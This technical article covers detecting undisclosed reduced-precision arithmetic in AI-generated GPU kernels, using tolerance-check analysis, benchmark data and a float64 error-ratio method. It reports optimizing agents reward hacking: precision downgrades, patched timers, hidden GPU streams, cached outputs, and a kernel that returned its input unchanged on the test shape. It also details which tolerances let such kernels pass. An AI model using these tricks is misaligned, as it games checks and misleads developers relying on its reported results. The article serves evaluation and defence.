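# Detecting reduced-precision arithmetic in AI-generated optimized code

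## Number formats, and why a switch to a shorter one can pass the test

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and a scale factor. Shorter formats make arithmetic faster but less accurate. Engineers in scientific computing and machine learning often trade accuracy for speed, and they normally document it. A *precision downgrade* is the same trade made without disclosure. The task declares one format, but the program does part of the computation in a shorter one and then converts the output back to the declared format.

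Downgrades matter more now that language models write numerical code and developers score the models on how fast that code runs. Much of this code consists of kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of machine learning on graphics processors (GPUs). The best-known test set, *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), contains 250 workloads written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A model receives the PyTorch program and has to return a faster replacement. The replacement counts as correct if its output is close enough to the original's, so a kernel that computes in a shorter format can pass. Detecting a downgrade means distinguishing such a kernel from one that keeps to the declared format, whose output also differs from the original's in the last digits.

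### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number has the form ±m × 2^E, which is scientific notation in base two. The significand m (also called the mantissa) is a binary number between 1 and 2, and the exponent E is a whole number. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) describes how the bits divide up: one bit for the sign, one field for the exponent, and one field for the significand's digits after the point. The digit before the point is always 1 for normal numbers, so the format doesn't store it. A format with 23 stored significand digits therefore has a precision p of 24.

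Because the number of digits is fixed, the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. This gap is called the *ulp*, short for "unit in the last place". In the 16-bit format FP16, which has p = 11, the ulp is about 0.001 just above 1. Between 1,024 and 2,048 the ulp is 1, so FP16 can hold only whole numbers in that range.

Rounding to the nearest representable number moves a value by at most half the gap between adjacent representable numbers. A real number z becomes z(1 + ε), where |ε| is at most the *unit roundoff*, u = 2^-p, regardless of the size of z. This bound fails only for numbers too large for the format and for the tiny "subnormal" numbers near zero, which have fewer significant digits.

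| Format | Exponent bits | Significand bits, with the hidden one | Unit roundoff | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 53 | 2^-53 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-16 | 1.80 × 10^308 |
| FP32 | 8 | 24 | 2^-24 ≈ 6.0 × 10^-8 | 3.40 × 10^38 |
| TF32 | 8 | 11 | 2^-11 ≈ 4.9 × 10^-4 | 3.40 × 10^38 |
| BF16 | 8 | 8 | 2^-8 ≈ 3.9 × 10^-3 | 3.39 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 5 | 11 | 2^-11 ≈ 4.9 × 10^-4 | 65,504 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 4 | 4 | 2^-4 ≈ 0.063 | 448 |
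| FP8 E5M2 | 5 | 3 | 2^-3 = 0.125 | 57,344 |

The exponent field sets the range. BF16 keeps the eight exponent bits of FP32 and so nearly all of its range, but only a third of its significant bits. FP16 has three more significant bits than BF16 but a far smaller range, and a result much above 65,504 becomes infinity. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) explains that E4M3 gains range without more exponent bits by using most of the bit patterns that other formats reserve for infinities and invalid results, which raises its largest value from 240 to 448.

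Checking data types won't reveal a switch from FP32 to TF32, because the numbers are still stored and labeled as FP32. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (Agullo, Anzt and colleagues, 2026) lists TF32 as 19 bits in arithmetic and 32 bits in storage. The hardware takes FP32 numbers and ignores the last 13 bits of each when it multiplies.

### Why shorter formats run faster

The number of logic gates needed to multiply two significands grows with the square of their length, so going from 24 bits to 8 shrinks that part of the multiplier to about a ninth. According to Lemieux and Overton, an FP32 multiplication on a chip of the 7-nanometre generation uses 1,310 femtojoules, and a BF16 multiplication uses 210. Chip designers can use the savings to fit in more multipliers. NVIDIA put many of them into *tensor cores*, which multiply small matrices in one step and first appeared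 in 2017 with FP16 inputs. Agullo and colleagues describe later tensor cores that also take BF16 or TF32 inputs and add up the products in FP32.

NVIDIA publishes these peak rates for a single Rubin GPU, the chip in its Vera Rubin NVL72 system:

| Format | Peak rate, trillion operations per second | Relative to FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 33 | 0.25 |
| FP32 | 130 | 1 |
| TF32 | 2,000 | 15 |
| FP16 or BF16 | 4,000 | 31 |
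| FP8 | 17,500 | 135 |

Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. At these peak rates, that takes 1.06 milliseconds in FP32 and 0.07 in TF32, a speedup of about fifteen times. Few legitimate optimizations speed up an already well-tuned matrix product by close to that much.

Shorter formats can also speed up code by reducing memory traffic. The same GPU moves 19.2 terabytes per second to and from its memory. An FP16 number takes two bytes instead of the four an FP32 number takes, but TF32 saves no memory. Operations that do little arithmetic per number, such as adding two vectors, are limited by memory speed, so they benefit most from narrower storage. The gain is limited when a task supplies FP32 inputs and requires FP32 outputs, because only the intermediate results that a kernel writes to memory can shrink.

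A kernel can also exceed the plain FP32 rate legitimately. In *precision emulation*, the program splits each long number into several short ones, multiplies the pieces on tensor cores and combines the results to recover the digits that a single short number would lose. NVIDIA gives a preliminary rate of 400 trillion operations per second for emulated FP32 matrix products on one Rubin GPU in its HGX platform, three times the native rate. Using tensor cores in an FP32 kernel is therefore suspicious but doesn't prove that the kernel reduced precision.

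### Where precision can drop, and what the task allows

A kernel that computes sums of products can lose digits in five places:

- **Inputs.** The kernel rounds the numbers it has read, say from FP32 to FP16, before it multiplies them. Moving an FP32 matrix product onto tensor cores usually involves this step.
- **Products.** The kernel rounds each product to a short format before adding it. Tensor cores avoid this particular loss, since the product of two 11-bit significands needs at most 22 bits and fits into FP32 exactly.
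- **Accumulator.** The running sum itself has too few digits. *MKEvolve* (2026) includes this among its deliberate faults: an attention kernel adds up the products of queries and keys in BF16 where it should use FP32.
- **Stored intermediates.** The kernel writes partial results to memory in a short format and reads them back later.
- **Output.** The kernel rounds the finished result and then widens it to the declared type.

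Every FP16 number is also an FP32 number, so converting an FP16 value back to FP32 is exact and keeps the error from the earlier rounding.

Whether any of this counts as a fault depends on the *precision plan*, which states the format a computation uses at each of these places. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) defines the plan formally. It fixes the format of every stored intermediate and output, the format of every accumulator, each step that scales numbers and converts them to a very short format, and the accuracy of functions such as the exponential. The programmer may still choose the order of additions, how to divide the work into blocks, and whether to use fused multiply-add instructions, which skip the rounding of a product. The programmer may not add roundings that the plan does not include. For example, a kernel might divide a long sum among groups of threads and store the partial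 sums in 16 bits. Unless the plan provides for that, the kernel is incorrect under Shi's definition, however small its error.

Low precision is often exactly right under such a plan. Typical normalization kernels load BF16 numbers, compute in FP32 and store BF16 again, and if the task declares this, there is nothing to detect. Cases are difficult when the task declares too little. Inspect Evals' *KernelBench*, the version of the benchmark that the UK AI Security Institute maintains, has one precision setting, FP32 by default, to cover all five places. In their standard prompt, Ouyang and colleagues ask for speedups and permit algorithmic changes but don't mention number formats. For one experiment they also wrote a prompt that lists the GPU's peak rates, including those of its TF32, FP16 and FP8 tensor cores. A model that picks TF32 after reading that prompt has broken an implied term of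 the task, though it is debatable how plainly the task implied it.

According to PyTorch's documentation, TF32 is off by default for matrix multiplications and on for convolutions. A reference convolution on FP32 data may therefore run in TF32, and a generated kernel that does the same has only copied the original's arithmetic. Before calling a kernel downgraded, someone has to specify what the plan leaves out, most importantly whether TF32 may replace FP32.

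### The tolerance check

Floating-point addition depends on order. A parallel kernel adds the same terms in a different order from the reference and gets slightly different digits, so a test cannot insist on identical output. The usual test accepts an output if every element satisfies

|output − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

where atol is an absolute allowance and rtol a relative one. KernelBench applies this test to five sets of random inputs. At the time of the original paper it set both allowances to 10^-2, as *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) records. The code that Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, quote is stricter for FP32 tasks: 10^-4 there, and still 10^-2 for FP16 and BF16, with the same number serving as atol and rtol. On the 2,638 kernels in the *Contract-Grade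 Verifier* comparison, the change lowered the share that passes from 93.7% to 84.6%.

A dot product of 4,096 terms, x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …, illustrates the size of these allowances. If every input is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each product averages 1/4, so the result is near 1,024. The reduced-precision version rounds the inputs to FP16 and keeps the sum in FP32.

An input between 1/2 and 1 is rounded to a multiple of 2^-11, an input between 1/4 and 1/2 to a multiple of 2^-12, and so on. When the gap between multiples is g and the rounding error is spread evenly over it, the error has variance g²/12. The average variance over the whole interval from 0 to 1 is 2^-20/84, which gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.000107 per input. If e and f are the errors of x and y, the error of their product is close to xf + ye. Since x² and y² average 1/3, the product's error has two thirds of the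 variance of an input's error, and its typical size is 0.000087. The errors of the 4,096 products are independent and can take either sign, so the typical error of their sum grows with the square root of their number and is 64 × 0.000087 ≈ 0.0056.

For a result of 1,024 the original setting allows a difference of 0.01 + 10.24 = 10.25, about 1,800 times the typical error. The stricter setting allows 0.1025, still 18 times as much. The same kind of calculation gives the effect of other changes to this dot product:

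| What the kernel does | Typical error | At 10^-2 (allows 10.25) | At 10^-4 (allows 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 throughout, terms added one by one | 0.0009 | passes | passes |
| Rounds inputs to FP16 or TF32 | 0.006 | passes | passes |
| Rounds inputs to BF16 | 0.045 | passes | about 2% of results fail |
| Truncates inputs to TF32 | 0.7, always too low | passes | fails |
| Rounds inputs to FP8 E4M3 | 0.7 | passes | about 9 in 10 results fail |
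| Rounds only the output to FP16 | up to 0.5 | passes | about 7 in 10 results fail |
| Keeps the running sum in FP16 | about 75 too low | fails | fails |
| Keeps the running sum in BF16 | stops at 256 | fails | fails |

The last row looks odd and has a simple cause. Between 256 and 512 neighbouring BF16 numbers are 2 apart, and every term of the sum is smaller than 1, so each further addition rounds straight back to 256. (Both accumulator rows assume a plain loop. A kernel that splits the sum into short pieces loses less.)

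At a tolerance of 10^-2, the check catches only the ruined accumulators, and even 8-bit inputs pass. At 10^-4 it also catches BF16 inputs, because a real matrix product has thousands of outputs that must all pass, and 2% of them fail. Inputs rounded to FP16 or TF32 still pass by a wide margin, and these are the formats that raise the peak rate by a factor of fifteen to thirty. These figures hold for positive inputs. By default, KernelBench draws inputs of both signs, whose products partly cancel, which changes how the error compares with the tolerance.

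Tightening the tolerance further can make the test reject correct code. Shi reports that PyTorch's general-purpose comparison function defaults to rtol = 1.3 × 10^-6 and atol = 10^-5 for FP32. In this example, those defaults would allow a difference of 0.0013, which would expose the FP16 inputs but also reject roughly one in ten results of the plain FP32 loop. A limit of 0.005 would separate the two kernels well on any sizeable matrix, but it is specific to this length of sum, these inputs and this order of addition, and a fixed tolerance has to work for every task in the benchmark.

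According to *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a tolerance of 10^-4 is too strict for kernels that add in a valid but different order. When its evaluation tightened the tolerance from 10^-3 to 10^-4, the share of GPT-5.5's kernels that passed on the simplest tasks fell from 99% to 83%. Summation order may well explain the drop, but reduced-precision inputs could cause failures in the same range, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate on those tasks was 83% at both tolerances. The pass rates alone therefore do not show which cause was responsible.

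Choosing a tolerance that separates correct outputs from wrong ones is harder for tasks declared in 16-bit formats, because even correct outputs are noisy. *MKEvolve* reports errors about 1,000 times larger in BF16 than in FP32. On its attention block, an absolute tolerance of 10^-3 rejected every correct output, while 10^-2 let two of five deliberate bugs through. Maintainers who face false alarms mostly loosen their tests. Shi searched the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries and estimates that maintainers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them.

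When the correct outputs are well below atol, the relative term hardly matters and almost anything passes, in any number format. METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI systems, removed KernelBench tasks whose outputs all fell between −0.01 and 0.01 (*Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, 2025). The benchmark's makers, Scaling Intelligence Lab, revised many tasks in *KernelBench v0.1* so that their outputs stay in the range that the tolerances assume. Agarwal and colleagues still found four tasks out of 60 on which a tensor of zeros passes at a tolerance of 10^-2, and two on which it passes at 10^-4. One of these tasks is a softmax over rows of 393,216 numbers, where each correct value is about 0.0000025. A kernel that filled in 0.3% of the output for this task passed, with a recorded speedup of 283 times.

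## How often optimizing agents lower precision, and how often output tests miss it

Kernels with lowered precision can pass the tolerance check, and optimizing agents do submit them. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) ran agents on a set of kernel-optimization problems and rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task as intended. The most common exploit was a precision downgrade, found in 259 kernels (6.4% of all submissions).

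### Downgrades in NVIDIA's agent runs

The benchmark has 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. Each problem comes with a PyTorch program that defines the correct output. For every problem, Lin and colleagues started several agents independently, gave them a fixed budget of time and money, and had them minimize run time. The agents could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages. They sent their solutions to a remote sandbox that tested correctness and measured speed, and a language model checked each submission for rule violations. After each round, the next group of agents received the valid solutions and could build on them.

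| Exploit | What the submitted code does | Submissions | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision downgrade | Computes in a shorter format, such as FP16 for an FP32 task, and converts the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Monkey patching | Replaces the functions that measure run time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Stream injection | Moves work to a GPU queue that the timer does not record | 100 | 2.5% |
| Cached output | Stores the result during the correctness test and returns it during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

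The percentages imply about 4,050 submissions. Only 79 of the 235 problems use FP32 as their main format, so the rate on those problems was probably well above 6.4%. If agents submitted equally often to every problem and all the downgrades were on FP32 tasks, about 19% of the FP32 submissions were downgraded. The true figure may be lower, because an agent can also lower a BF16 task to FP8.

These submissions are not independent, because a downgrade that got past every check in the first round could become the starting point for many later solutions. The restriction to PyTorch also matters, because an agent can lower precision there with a single conversion call, which is easy for a reviewer to spot. Custom CUDA code offers more ways to lower precision and more places to hide the change. Lin and colleagues don't name the language model behind the agents, and their count includes only the downgrades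 they caught.

The count also depends on what the benchmark forbids. Lin and colleagues allow a kernel to compute in a shorter format if the input and output data types match and the result meets tight tolerances, because some problems don't need all 32 bits. For BF16 and FP32 problems, they set the tolerances by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs and adding 25% to the absolute tolerance those runs require. A precision plan as Shi defines it forbids any extra rounding, so the same kernel can be acceptable under NVIDIA's output-based rule and incorrect under the plan. Lin and colleagues don't explain how they separated the 259 rejected kernels from permitted ones. They list tighter tolerances as the defence against downgrades, but they don't report separately how many kernels the numerical tests caught and how many the language model's review caught.

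Other researchers treat lower precision as an ordinary optimization. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes agents that work on KernelBench with FP32 inputs and outputs. To estimate how much faster a kernel could still become, the study calculates the shortest run time the hardware permits with FP16 arithmetic. An agent that approached this limit would be doing what Lin and colleagues list as an exploit, unless its output met their tight tolerances.

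### Injected faults that the tolerance check misses

Measuring what a test misses requires kernels that are known to be wrong. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, produced them by *mutation*, which means making one deliberate change to a correct program. For 188 KernelBench problems, they took correct CUDA implementations that a language model had written and an automatic test had compared with the references. They then applied 124 fixed rewriting rules, which include swapping a plus for a minus, deleting a synchronization barrier, and passing a result through an FP16 variable before storing it.

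The rules produced 10,303 mutants. Of these, 1,594 did not compile, and 456 were duplicates or had no effect on the computation. For 7,384 of the remaining 8,253, Du and colleagues found an input on which the mutant fails and the correct kernel passes. They scored the check only on those 7,384, since a mutant that no valid input exposes may not be a fault.

KernelBench's own check, with five random inputs per problem, missed 1,248 of the 7,384 mutants, or 16.9%. The miss rate varied widely with the kind of fault:

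| Kind of fault | Mutants with a detecting input | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as + changed to − | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic, such as a different rule for ties | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary, such as a skipped last element | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | 271 | 78.6% |

The precision group includes downgrades such as FP16 accumulators, but also fast approximations of the exponential, missing safety constants and slightly wrong coefficients. The rule closest to a typical downgrade rounds a stored result to FP16 and widens it again. It accounts for 183 of the group's 271 mutants, and the check missed 169 of those 183 (92%). The check missed about half of the other 88.

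Du and colleagues scored the check at KernelBench's original tolerance of 10^-2, which explains the 92%. Rounding to FP16 changes a number by at most 2^-11 of its size, or about 0.05%, and the check allows 1%. A final output rounded to FP16 therefore cannot fail this check through rounding alone, as long as it stays within FP16's range. The inputs that expose these mutants presumably either push a value out of FP16's range or make a small error in an intermediate result grow in later steps. A test cannot simply use ever larger inputs, because correct kernels start to fail above a certain input size, which Du and colleagues also measured.

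For FP32 tasks, the code that Agarwal and colleagues quote now sets the tolerance to 10^-4, which is small enough to expose FP16 rounding in some outputs. Whether it does depends on their size. For an output between 1/4 and 1/2, rounding to FP16 causes an error of at most 2^-13, or 0.000122. The check allows at least 0.0001 + 0.0001 × 0.25 = 0.000125, so the output always passes. Between 1 and 2 the error can reach 0.00049 and the allowance is 0.0002 to 0.0003, so about half of the outputs fail. The same calculation for other settings shows when a kernel that is otherwise accurate is certain to pass after rounding its final output:

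| Final output rounded to | Tolerance 10^-2 | Tolerance 10^-3 | Tolerance 10^-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | always, within FP16's range | always, within FP16's range | if all outputs are below 0.5 in size |
| BF16 | always | if all outputs are below 0.5 in size | if all outputs are below 0.03 in size |

A kernel with thousands of outputs above these limits will almost certainly fail. At a tolerance of 10^-4, the check should therefore catch many of the FP16 stores that it missed at 10^-2, so its current miss rate on FP32 tasks is probably lower than 78.6%. Du and colleagues give no miss rate for 10^-4. The 10^-2 tolerance still applies to tasks declared in FP16 or BF16.

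The mutants also leave out the downgrade with the largest speed gain, which is rounding the inputs of a matrix product to FP16 or TF32. None of the rules does this, and the mutants are variations on plain CUDA loops that don't use tensor cores. In the earlier dot product of 4,096 positive terms, this rounding passed at 10^-4 by a wide margin. If the mutants included it, the miss rate for precision faults could be high even at the present setting.

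The overall figure of 16.9% depends on the mix of injected faults, which is not a sample of the faults that agents produce. Du and colleagues' rules create one mutant at every place where the source matches a pattern, and kernels contain many plus and multiplication signs, so arithmetic faults dominate the total. If an agent's typical fault were a rounded output, a tolerance of 10^-2 would miss a much larger share of its faults.

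As a check on realism, Du and colleagues had a language model write optimized kernels for 60 problems and found three incorrect ones. One did not compile, one crashed on a misaligned memory access, and one returned wrong values. They judged correctness by comparing the kernels with the official reference, so a kernel that lowered precision but stayed within the tolerance would have counted as correct.

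A second mutation study supports this finding, though its numbers are small. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song et al., 2026) tested mutants on up to five random inputs with a tolerance of 10^-2. The check missed 77 (12.5%) of the 616 mutants shown to behave differently from the original. Among changes to numerical behaviour, such as shorter accumulators and removed format conversions, it missed 10 of 23.

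### How an FP32 baseline inflates the gain

An agent benefits from lowering precision only if the benchmark rewards the extra speed. KernelBench's standard evaluation compares each kernel with PyTorch running in FP32. Suppose a matrix product takes 8 milliseconds in FP32 and 1 millisecond in TF32, a ratio that *KernelBench-Verified* gives as the upper end for recent NVIDIA GPUs. A generated kernel that uses TF32 and takes 1.25 milliseconds then scores a speedup of 6.4. But a PyTorch user can switch on TF32 with one line of code and finish in 1 millisecond. Against that baseline the kernel's speedup is 0.8, so the generated code is slower than PyTorch's and the whole gain came from the number format.

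*KernelBench-Verified* measured this effect for seven language models in 2026. Each model wrote five kernels per problem, and the fastest correct one counted. The evaluation enabled TF32 for the PyTorch baseline and required each kernel to pass on hidden inputs, which were the original inputs and copies of them multiplied by 3, 0.01 or −1. With both changes, the average speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch.

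On problems that chain several operations, often including a matrix product or convolution, the TF32 baseline caused most of the drop in GPT-5.5's average. It lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden inputs lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the baseline then lowered it to 0.90.

The hidden inputs mainly catch a different kind of shortcut. GPT-5.5's kernel for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the test's exact shape. All the test inputs in that version of the benchmark were positive, so the kernel passed with a 374-fold speedup. Negating the inputs exposed the shortcut. A language-model audit of the kernels that still beat PyTorch led to only four more confirmed shortcuts.

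Scaled inputs do little to expose reduced precision. Tripling both inputs of a matrix product multiplies the result and its rounding error by nine. Negation leaves the size of the error unchanged. Multiplying the inputs by 0.01 makes the test more lenient, since the fixed absolute allowance becomes larger relative to the output. The evaluation's tolerance for FP32 is 10^-3, and a final output rounded to FP16 always passes at that tolerance. When Du and colleagues ran this protocol on their mutants, it detected 8.5 percentage points more of them than the official check at 10^-2. The hidden inputs contributed 4.0 points and the tighter tolerance 4.5.

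*KernelBench-Verified* thus still counts most downgraded kernels as correct, but removes the credit they gain from TF32. This is fair if the task permits TF32, but if the task requires FP32, it puts kernels that comply at a disadvantage because they are compared with a baseline in a faster format.

For the same reason, the fall from 1.43 to 0.88 is weak evidence of how many kernels used reduced precision. A faster baseline lowers the speedup of every kernel that spends its time on matrix products, including those that compute in full FP32. On 59 of the 250 problems, the new baseline cut at least one model's speedup by half or more, but those kernels could have used either full FP32 or the lower-precision format.

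The models do better when the task and the baseline use the same format. In a separate run with both in BF16, where PyTorch uses tensor cores by default, GPT-5.5 reached an average speedup of 1.63 on the chained operations. *KernelBench-Verified* attributes this to fusion, in which the kernels combine several steps and avoid writing intermediate results to memory. However, the tolerance in that run was 10^-2, so the test could not always rule out a further downgrade to FP8.

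### Released kernels under stricter tests

Natural kernels also fail stricter tests, but it is harder to establish why. Li and colleagues collected 838 CUDA kernels from three public collections. Of these, 548 passed a basic test of five random inputs at a tolerance of 10^-4, but 136 of those 548 failed additional FP32 tests with other inputs, such as very large values or values at the edge of the allowed range. Some of these failures were unrelated to precision. For example, one kernel overwrote its own input.

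To isolate the effect of the tolerance, Li and colleagues tested 668 of the kernels on five random inputs at two tolerances. Of these, 109 failed at 10^-2 and 160 at 10^-4. The 51 additional failures may come from reduced precision, because FP16 or TF32 arithmetic often causes errors between those two limits. Adding the terms of a long sum in a different order can also cause errors of this size, and Li and colleagues did not trace the causes or record whether TF32 was on. They chose these kernels because an earlier test had flagged them, so the failure rate doesn't apply to released kernels in general.

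Tests in production libraries can be looser than those in benchmarks. In the 11 open-source libraries that Shi examined, 178 of the 397 relative tolerances for BF16 were at least 1.6 × 10^-2, PyTorch's default for that format. One test in vLLM, a library for running language models, set both the relative and absolute tolerances to 0.5 and missed a memory error that corrupted outputs. An in-range output rounded to any of the formats discussed here, even an 8-bit one, would also pass at that setting.

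## Comparing the output with a float64 reference

KernelBench uses PyTorch's FP32 output as the correct answer, so the measured difference includes both the kernel's rounding errors and PyTorch's. Running the reference in float64 removes nearly all of PyTorch's share, because float64's rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller than FP32's. A tester can usually treat the float64 output as exact and measure how far each implementation's output is from it.

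### The procedure and the error ratio

1. Draw the inputs in the declared format, such as FP32, and fix any weights in their declared format too.
2. Convert those exact values to float64. This loses nothing, because every FP32, FP16 or BF16 number is also a float64 number.
3. Run the reference program in float64.
4. Run the candidate kernel on the original inputs. On the same inputs, run a trusted implementation that keeps to the declared precision, for instance PyTorch with TF32 switched off.
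5. Widen both outputs to float64, subtract the reference from each, and compute the root-mean-square (RMS) error over all elements.
6. Divide the candidate's RMS error by the trusted implementation's.

The candidate's error alone is hard to interpret because it depends on the size of the inputs and the length of the sums as well as the precision. The trusted implementation's error shows how much inaccuracy the declared precision causes on the same inputs. If the candidate respects that precision and adds in a similar order, the ratio of its error to the trusted implementation's should be near 1.

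The earlier dot product of 4,096 terms, with inputs between 0 and 1, shows the difference. In a plain FP32 loop, half of the additions happen while the running sum is between 512 and 1,024, where neighbouring FP32 numbers are 2^-14 apart. Each of these 2,048 additions contributes an error variance of 2^-28/12. The earlier additions involve smaller sums and add another seventh to the total. The typical error of the loop is the square root of that total, about 0.00085. A kernel that first rounds the inputs to FP16 and then runs the same loop has a typical error of 0.0056, so its ratio is 6.6. The same calculation for other inputs gives:

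| Test | Typical result | Error of the FP32 loop | Error with FP16 inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 terms, inputs from 0 to 1 | 1,024 | 0.00085 | 0.0056 | 6.6 |
| The same inputs multiplied by 8 | 65,536 | 0.054 | 0.36 | 6.6 |
| 256 terms, inputs from 0 to 1 | 64 | 0.000013 | 0.0014 | about 100 |
| 4,096 terms, normally distributed inputs of both signs | ±64 | 0.00007 | 0.019 | about 250 |

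With the larger inputs, the FP32 loop has an error of 0.054, almost ten times the downgraded kernel's error in the first row. So no single limit on the error separates the two kernels in all four tests, but a limit of 3 on the ratio would.

The ratio also depends on how the trusted implementation adds. For positive terms, the error of a plain loop grows with the number of terms to the power 1.5, while the error from rounded inputs grows with the square root. At 65,536 terms the loop's error dominates, and the downgraded kernel's ratio falls to 1.08. If the trusted implementation instead adds the 4,096-term sum in 64 blocks of 64 terms, its error drops from 0.00085 to 0.00011, and the downgraded kernel's ratio rises to about 50. But a compliant FP32 kernel that uses a plain loop then has a ratio of 8, so a limit of 3 would reject it. The tester therefore needs a trusted implementation that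 adds in a similar order to the candidate, or a computed bound on the error that any permitted order can cause.

### How PyTorch applies the ratio

PyTorch uses this ratio to test its compiler. Its comparison function accepts an output if its RMS error is at most twice the trusted implementation's, plus a tenth of the test's tolerance. The factor is three instead of two if the output is BF16, the tensor has fewer than 1,000 elements, or the test's tolerance is at least 0.02. Yang added a test in *Misc accuracy improvements on minifier* to show that RMS error works better than atol and rtol.

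The function needs changes before it can detect downgrades, because it computes the ratio only for outputs that fail an ordinary tolerance check. By default that check uses 10^-4 for both allowances. In the first row of the table it allows a difference of 0.10, so the kernel with FP16 inputs passes and PyTorch never computes its ratio of 6.6. This order makes sense for a compiler test, where the ratio excuses harmless differences, but a tester looking for downgrades has to compute the ratio every time. The tester also has to remove the extra tenth of the tolerance, 10^-5 by default, when outputs are tiny, because in the earlier softmax over rows of 393,216 numbers it is four times as large as a typical correct value.

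The ratio is unreliable for outputs with very few numbers. With a single output number, it is one random error divided by another. If both errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the ratio exceeds 3 in about 20% of cases, even though the implementations are equally accurate. With 1,000 independent outputs, it usually stays within a few percent of 1. A PyTorch developer encountered this problem with a one-number tensor, where the candidate's error was 0.298 and the trusted implementation's was 0.052, a ratio of 5.7. The developer attributed this to noise and added an option to allow larger ratios for small tensors. With that option on, the tests in PyTorch's *test_utils.py* accept a ratio of 4 for 100 numbers and 7 for a single number. Allowing larger ratios would make a downgrade detector less sensitive, but it can instead pool the squared errors from many random inputs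 before dividing.

PyTorch later changed the function to accept an output when both RMS errors are NaN, the marker for an invalid result. One NaN element makes the RMS error of the whole tensor NaN, so a detector that copied this rule could accept a kernel whose other output elements are badly wrong.

### When the reference is less accurate than the kernel

A reference in the declared precision can be the less accurate of the two programs. Shi gives an example from Liger-Kernel, an open-source library of kernels for training language models. RMSNorm divides each row of numbers by its root mean square, and the example is one element of its gradient in BF16:

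| Source of the value | Value |
|---|---|
| Liger's kernel | 0.00146484 |
| Float64 reference | 0.00146491 |
| PyTorch in BF16 | 0.0018158 |

The kernel's value is the BF16 number closest to the float64 result, so no BF16 output could be better. PyTorch's value is 24% too high, 46 BF16 steps from the kernel's. The two outputs differ by 0.00035, but PyTorch's default tolerance for BF16 allows a difference of only about 0.00004 here, so the test rejects the correct kernel. PyTorch is probably less accurate because it runs the formula as a chain of separate operations and stores each result in BF16, while the kernel keeps its intermediates in FP32.

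In Shi's tests with PyTorch as the reference, the default tolerances rejected 404 of 1,680 runs of correct Liger kernels (24%) and all 480 runs of correct vLLM kernels.

The error ratio has the same weakness if the trusted implementation is this inaccurate. Rounding the gradient element above to the 8-bit format E5M2 would change it by at most 12.5%, about half of PyTorch's error. A kernel that rounded an accurate result this way would have a ratio of at most about 0.5 on this element and appear very accurate. The trusted implementation should therefore perform only the roundings that the precision plan lists.

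A reference can also run at lower precision than its data types suggest, as PyTorch's FP32 convolutions do by default. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), even multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix can change it in TF32. In the dot product of 4,096 positive terms, truncating the inputs to TF32 makes the result about 0.7 too low. A kernel that computes in FP32 as declared then fails against a truncated reference, because it differs by about 0.7 and a tolerance of 10^-4 allows only 0.10. A TF32 kernel that truncates in the same way passes because it repeats the reference's error.

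Against float64, the two errors are 0.0009 and 0.7, and the order is right again. PyTorch's TF32 settings don't affect float64 operations, but they do affect the trusted FP32 implementation. If that implementation runs in TF32, a downgraded kernel gets a ratio near 1. Tasks with 16-bit inputs have a similar problem. By default, PyTorch lets some GPUs round partial sums to BF16 during a BF16 matrix product, which violates any plan that requires FP32 accumulators.

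### Mistakes in building the float64 reference

Mistakes in the float64 run can be hard to notice because the output still looks plausible. The inputs are the first thing to check. A random number generator started from the same seed can return different numbers in float64, so regenerating the inputs may give the reference different values from the kernel's. This mistake is easier to notice because every kernel then fails.

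A less visible mistake is to draw the inputs in float64, pass them unrounded to the reference and round them only for the kernels. The measured errors of both kernels then include this rounding. If the dot product above takes FP16 inputs, the rounding adds a typical error of 0.0056 to both, several times the error from the FP32 additions. A moderate fault in the additions then barely changes the ratio. With FP32 inputs, the rounding error is 8,192 times smaller and harmless.

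The tester also has to copy the model's existing weights and convert the copy to float64, because creating the model again usually draws new random weights. PyTorch's `double()` method converts a model in place, so without a copy, the trusted FP32 run either stops with a type error or itself uses float64. In the second case, its error drops to almost zero and every candidate looks downgraded. `double()` also skips tensors that the programmer stored as ordinary attributes. These stay in FP32, which is harmless where the program multiplies them element by element with float64 numbers, because PyTorch widens them exactly. But if the program first computes something from the weights alone, such as an exponential, that step still runs in FP32.

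Explicit conversions in the reference program can also reduce its precision. A normalization written for BF16 data often converts its input to FP32 before squaring it. In a float64 run, the same line rounds the input to FP32, so the result is only about as accurate as FP32. Constants stored in FP32 have a smaller effect. The FP32 version of 0.1 is too large by 1.5 parts in 100 million, which matters only if later steps amplify the difference. Checking that every intermediate result is in float64 finds most of these lines, but misses a number that the program rounds to FP32 and immediately converts back to float64.

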